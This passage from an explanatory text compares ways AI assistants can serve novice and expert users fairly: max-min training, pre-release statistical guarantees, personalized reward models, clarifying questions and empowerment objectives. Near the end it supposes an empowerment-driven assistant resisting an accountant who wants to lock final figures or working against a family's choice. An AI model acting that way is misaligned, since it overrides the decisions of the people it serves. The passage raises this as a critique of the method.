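|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attainable | 97 | 90 | 30 | – | – |
| Help at once | 95 | 65 | 20 | 88.3 | 25 |
| Ask first | 90 | 85 | 28 | 86.4 | 7 |
| Wait for strong evidence | 60 | 60 | 30 | 58.5 | 37 |

Helping at once has the highest average score, waiting has the highest minimum, and asking first has the smallest maximum shortfall. Compared with asking first, waiting scores 2 points higher for users with unclear signals, but 30 points lower for each expert and 25 points lower for each novice.

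Minimizing the shortfall requires the developer to estimate the best attainable result for every type of user, which usually means training a separate policy for each. The estimate also depends on the kinds of help the developer has considered. If a larger button would raise the third group's best score from 30 to 80 but no policy can enlarge buttons, their shortfall will look small and training will do little for them.

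Villin and colleagues also tested their methods in a version of Overcooked, where each soup earned both players 20 points. The agent trained with ten simulated partners, who differed in how much they valued other players' rewards and how strongly they avoided penalties. With ten new partners produced in the same way, the results were:

| What training aimed for | Average score | Lowest score | Largest shortfall |
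|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 |
| Highest minimum (max-min) | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 |
| Smallest maximum shortfall | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 |

Here max-min training raised both the average and the lowest score. It also had the higher average with the training partners (266.9 against 209.7), although training to maximize the average should do best there if it runs long enough. Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing mix of partners sped up learning by acting as a curriculum. Protecting the worst-served partner may therefore still lower the average once both methods have finished learning.

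They also proved a limit on how far the lowest score can fall with new partners who behave similarly to the training partners. The limit grows with the square of the game's length. In the prisoner's dilemma test, the lowest score stayed at 3, but the limit would have allowed it to fall by about 11 points, so it guaranteed nothing.

None of these tests involved people. Hashimoto and colleagues' autocomplete experiment provides some evidence from people for protecting the worst-served users, and their method did not require information about which group each user belonged to. In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, a max-min method for chatbots.

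### Guarantees before release

A developer can also refuse to release a policy until there is strong evidence that it meets a minimum standard. Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues (2025), in *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, build on a framework that Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2019. It requires

P(*g*(π) ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here *g*(π) measures how far the policy exceeds the standard, and δ is the accepted risk of approving a policy that falls short. For example, *g* could be novices' success rate minus 80%, with δ set at 5%.

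Suppose 85% of the novices who try a new policy succeed. With 50 novices, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is above about 77%, so the policy fails the test. With 200 novices and the same success rate, the lower limit is about 81%, so the policy passes.

Zorzi and colleagues use records of earlier policies to avoid trying untested ones on partners. They use part of the data to learn how the environment responds and to match each partner to the listed type that fits best. They use the rest to estimate how each candidate policy would have performed, giving more weight to recorded actions that the candidate would be likely to take. The algorithm calculates a cautious lower limit on each candidate's performance, discards candidates whose limit is below the standard, and returns the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. If none passes, it returns "No Solution".

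The experiments used three small games with simulated partners. In a game where three agents had to coordinate their moves, choosing the policy with the best estimated reward led to an unreliable choice 10% to 25% of the time, while the new method never made one. In a two-player form of blackjack and a game about collecting food, the new method needed about 5,000 recorded games before it regularly approved any policy. With very little data, the less strict of its two statistical tests occasionally approved a bad policy in blackjack.

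If only 5% of users are novices, collecting 5,000 novice sessions takes about 100,000 sessions in all. The small groups that benefit most from the protection therefore take the longest to provide enough evidence. When the result is "No Solution", the developer has to withhold the new version either from everyone or only from the group that lacks evidence. The second option avoids giving that group untested help but could widen the gap.

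The guarantee also assumes that partners behave the same way after release as in the records, and that their behaviour does not depend on the assistant's policy. Beginners improve with practice and may learn different habits from a different assistant, so a developer would need to repeat the test as users change.

### Learning each person's preferences

Instead of choosing one compromise for everybody, a developer can train a reward model that adjusts to each person. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, do this by adding a latent variable *z*, a short list of numbers that represents what the model has inferred about a user. The chance that this user prefers answer A to answer B is

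P(A over B | *z*) = exp(*r*(A, *z*)) / [exp(*r*(A, *z*)) + exp(*r*(B, *z*))]

Here *r*(A, *z*) is the score of answer A for a user with a given *z*. One network, the encoder, estimates *z* from a few of the user's earlier choices, and another uses *z* to score new answers. Training rewards correct predictions of users' choices and penalizes estimates of *z* that stray far from a common starting distribution, so nobody has to label users as novices or experts.

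Poddar and colleagues tested a personalized reward model with artificial users, some of whom always preferred the more helpful answer and others the more honest one. They removed comparisons on which the users agreed. With Llama 2, the personalized model predicted 76% of choices correctly and a pooled model 47%. With the smaller GPT-2 and four types of user, the personalized model scored 61% and the pooled one 53%.

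The encoder has no choices to work from when a user is new, so the model has to start with a general estimate, which suits the majority better. Suppose 90% of users are experts who prefer brief answers and choose them 95% of the time, and 10% are novices who prefer detailed answers but choose them only 65% of the time. An assistant that uses these figures will give everyone brief answers at first. It will still favour brief answers for 58% of novices after two comparisons, 13% after four and 3% after eight. At each of these points, it will wrongly switch fewer than 2% of experts to detailed answers.

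Novices have to answer more questions than experts before they get the right kind of help, partly because their choices are less consistent. When Poddar and colleagues reversed 25% of the choices that the encoder read, the personalized model still beat the pooled one, but the two did equally well at 50%, where the choices carried no information. The method was more resistant to such errors when it had more choices from each user. In simulated control tasks, selecting the most informative comparisons achieved the same results with half as many questions.

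The model can also fail to personalize even when it has the data. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that Poddar and colleagues' method could suffer from posterior collapse, in which the encoder gives almost the same *z* for every user and the scoring network learns to predict choices without it. The model then behaves like a pooled model, with the same bias towards the majority.

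In Kim and Kim's tests with four types of user, the original method collapsed at every setting they tried. One version predicted 57.03% of choices correctly, compared with 57.07% for an ordinary pooled model. A developer could detect the collapse by checking whether *z* varies between users.

Their solution creates an imaginary opposite for each user by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in every comparison. Training then pushes the encoder to give the two users opposite average values of *z* with the same uncertainty. This prevented the collapse, raised accuracy to 61.56%, and added less than 2% to computing time. With only two types of user, the gain over the original method was about one percentage point.

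Kim and Kim acknowledge that giving comparisons can burden users and may seem unnecessary to them. Comparisons also show only which answer a user prefers, so a novice who keeps choosing simple but wrong explanations could teach the model to give more of them.

### Asking what users know

An assistant can avoid some of this guesswork by asking users about their knowledge. In *Clarify User Expertise*, Cao and Huang (2026) first tested how consistently GPT-4o could judge a person's expertise from one question. They asked it five times about each of 50 questions from two exam sets. When asked directly, it answered "unknown" 28% of the time on one set and 83% on the other, and its five answers to the same question often differed.

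The PASSING method asks follow-up questions before it answers. It looks for evidence of what the person knows, what information they rely on, how they judge what is important, how they reach decisions and how involved they feel. It stops when it has evidence on every point or reaches a set limit. On average, it needed only 1.2 rounds of questions. The researchers developed its questioning strategies in conversations with simulated users, who knew only the concepts suited to their level and could refuse to answer.

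In tests with people, PASSING identified the correct skill level out of five 56% to 77% of the time, depending on the language model and the exam. A method that used only earlier conversations was right 16% to 20% of the time, no better than guessing. Participants rated PASSING's answers between 4.55 and 4.74 out of 5 for comprehensibility, compared with 3.26 to 3.47 for the other method's answers.

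But the participants were ten graduate students in computer science and AI, and the researchers had told them which skill level to play. Each student had ten conversations at every level, with a guide to how someone at that level thinks and a list of concepts they would know. The results show that PASSING can often recover an assigned role. Real novices may not know what they are missing, and may be less patient with questions when they need an answer.

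Whether a question is worth asking depends on what the assistant already knows about the user and how much the question would burden them. An assistant that asks everyone the same questions ignores both. In an earlier example, a tutorial raised a novice's score by 2 points and lowered an expert's by 3, and asking lowered everyone's score by 0.2. Asking is the best choice there when the probability that the user is a novice is between 10% and 93%. If asking lowers the score by 0.5 instead, because typing is difficult for this user or the task is urgent, the range shrinks to 25% to 83%.

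Wrong answers reduce the benefit further. Suppose there is a 35% chance that the user is a novice, 30% of novices call themselves experts, and 10% of experts call themselves novices. The average benefit of asking then falls from 0.5 points to about 0.1. The novices who overrate themselves get no tutorial, although they may need it most. Questions about particular concepts could catch some of these errors, but they take longer than asking for a skill level.

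Storing the answers would reduce the number of questions. At 1.2 rounds per request, someone who makes ten requests a day would otherwise go through 12 extra rounds a day. But a stored profile goes out of date as the person learns, and it records what they do not know. It could also reveal a disability, or embarrass an employee whose manager can see it. A narrow note such as "new to pivot tables" exposes less than a general one such as "not good with numbers". The assistant could also delete its notes after each session, but it would then have to ask again.

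### Letting users correct the estimate

If an assistant shows users its estimate of them, they can correct it. This would help an expert who uses a screen reader and whose long pauses make her look like a novice. Lumière let users state their skill in a menu, and Chen and colleagues' dashboard displayed a chatbot's estimates of the user during the conversation.

Correcting an estimate of skill should also change how the assistant interprets what the user has already done. In the two-goal example, after the actions *a*, *a*, *b*, the assistant put goal A at 85%, with a 35% chance that the user was a novice. If the user says she is an expert and the assistant treats this as certain, goal A rises to 95%. If the assistant instead assumes that experts and novices each state their skill correctly 90% of the time, the chance that she is a novice falls to about 6%, and goal A rises to 93%. Allowing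 for mistaken statements lowers the probability of goal A by only two percentage points here, and it lets the assistant revise its estimate of her skill if she continues to make mistakes.

Correcting the estimate of a user's skill is easy when the program stores skill as a separate number. Holmov and colleagues found that in a chatbot, correcting the estimate of one trait can also change the estimates of others.

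Users also need to notice that the estimate is wrong and find the control. A person who gets an incomplete answer may never suspect that the chatbot underestimated them, so the control could help confident users most. Controls can do harm even when they work as intended, as the saved preference for short, simple answers did in Cahyono's tests. A safer control would change the length and wording but keep the facts that every user needs.

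There is little evidence on whether editable estimates narrow the gap between novices and experts. A test would need to compare both groups with and without the editing feature, and count the people who never use it.

### Help without a goal estimate

An assistant can also try to give people more control over what happens next, without estimating what they want. Researchers call this control "empowerment". A robot might move a box out of a corridor so a person can reach either room, and a spreadsheet assistant might save a copy before a risky command so the user can return to the earlier version.

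*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) measures empowerment by how much a person's current action affects the future:

*E* = E[Σₜ γᵗ × *I*(*a*ₜ; *s*⁺ | *s*ₜ)]

Here *a*ₜ is the person's action, *s*ₜ the current state and *s*⁺ a later state. The mutual information *I* measures how much knowing the action improves a prediction of the later state. It is zero if the same thing happens whatever the person does. It is one bit if the person is equally likely to take either of two actions and each leads to a different result. The assistant learns to predict the later state both with and without knowing the person's action, and receives a reward for making the two predictions differ.

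The paper also proves a link between empowerment and what people want. For noisy-choice users and a long enough planning horizon,

*J* ≥ (*e* / β) × √*E*

where *J* is the person's average reward and *e* is about 2.718. More empowerment therefore guarantees a higher minimum for the average reward. The proof assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen, and that every state is reachable. Real goals are much more concentrated, since few people want a spreadsheet full of random numbers.

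The method was tested in Overcooked with a simulated person trained to imitate human players. These are the scores in three kitchens:

| Kitchen | Empowerment | Inferring the reward | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

The empowerment method did best in all three kitchens. But the method that inferred the reward did no better than a random assistant in one kitchen and much worse in another, so the comparison was with weak goal inference. An older empowerment method did worse than the random assistant in all three.

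Empowerment could help people whose goals are unusual or hard to infer. But the assistant still has to observe their actions correctly, which is difficult if a switch often records the wrong one. Empowerment also increases the effect of users' mistakes. In the two-goal example, an assistant could maximize a user's immediate influence by letting their first action decide the outcome, which would make the gap between experts and novices as large as when the assistant helped at once. Planning further ahead could reduce the gap if it led the assistant to keep actions reversible. With empowerment, experts with obvious goals would also lose an assistant that can finish the task for them.

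Some goals also require giving up options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that decides to have a child, which limits where they can travel on holiday. An assistant that valued only the family's options would work against this decision. A spreadsheet assistant of the same kind might resist an accountant who wanted to lock the final figures.

When several people share an environment, the developer also has to decide whose control to increase. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studied an assistant that helped one person in a simulated grid while a bystander was present. In one setting, the bystander started in a corner, trapped by a box. An assistant that inferred the user's goal had no reason to move the box, because the goal never appeared in that corner. An assistant that aimed to empower the user also left the bystander trapped,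 but the bystander lost less control, because the assistant valued the user's access to the whole grid. Similarly, an assistant in a shared spreadsheet could help an expert reorganize the sheets and leave a beginner unable to find anything.
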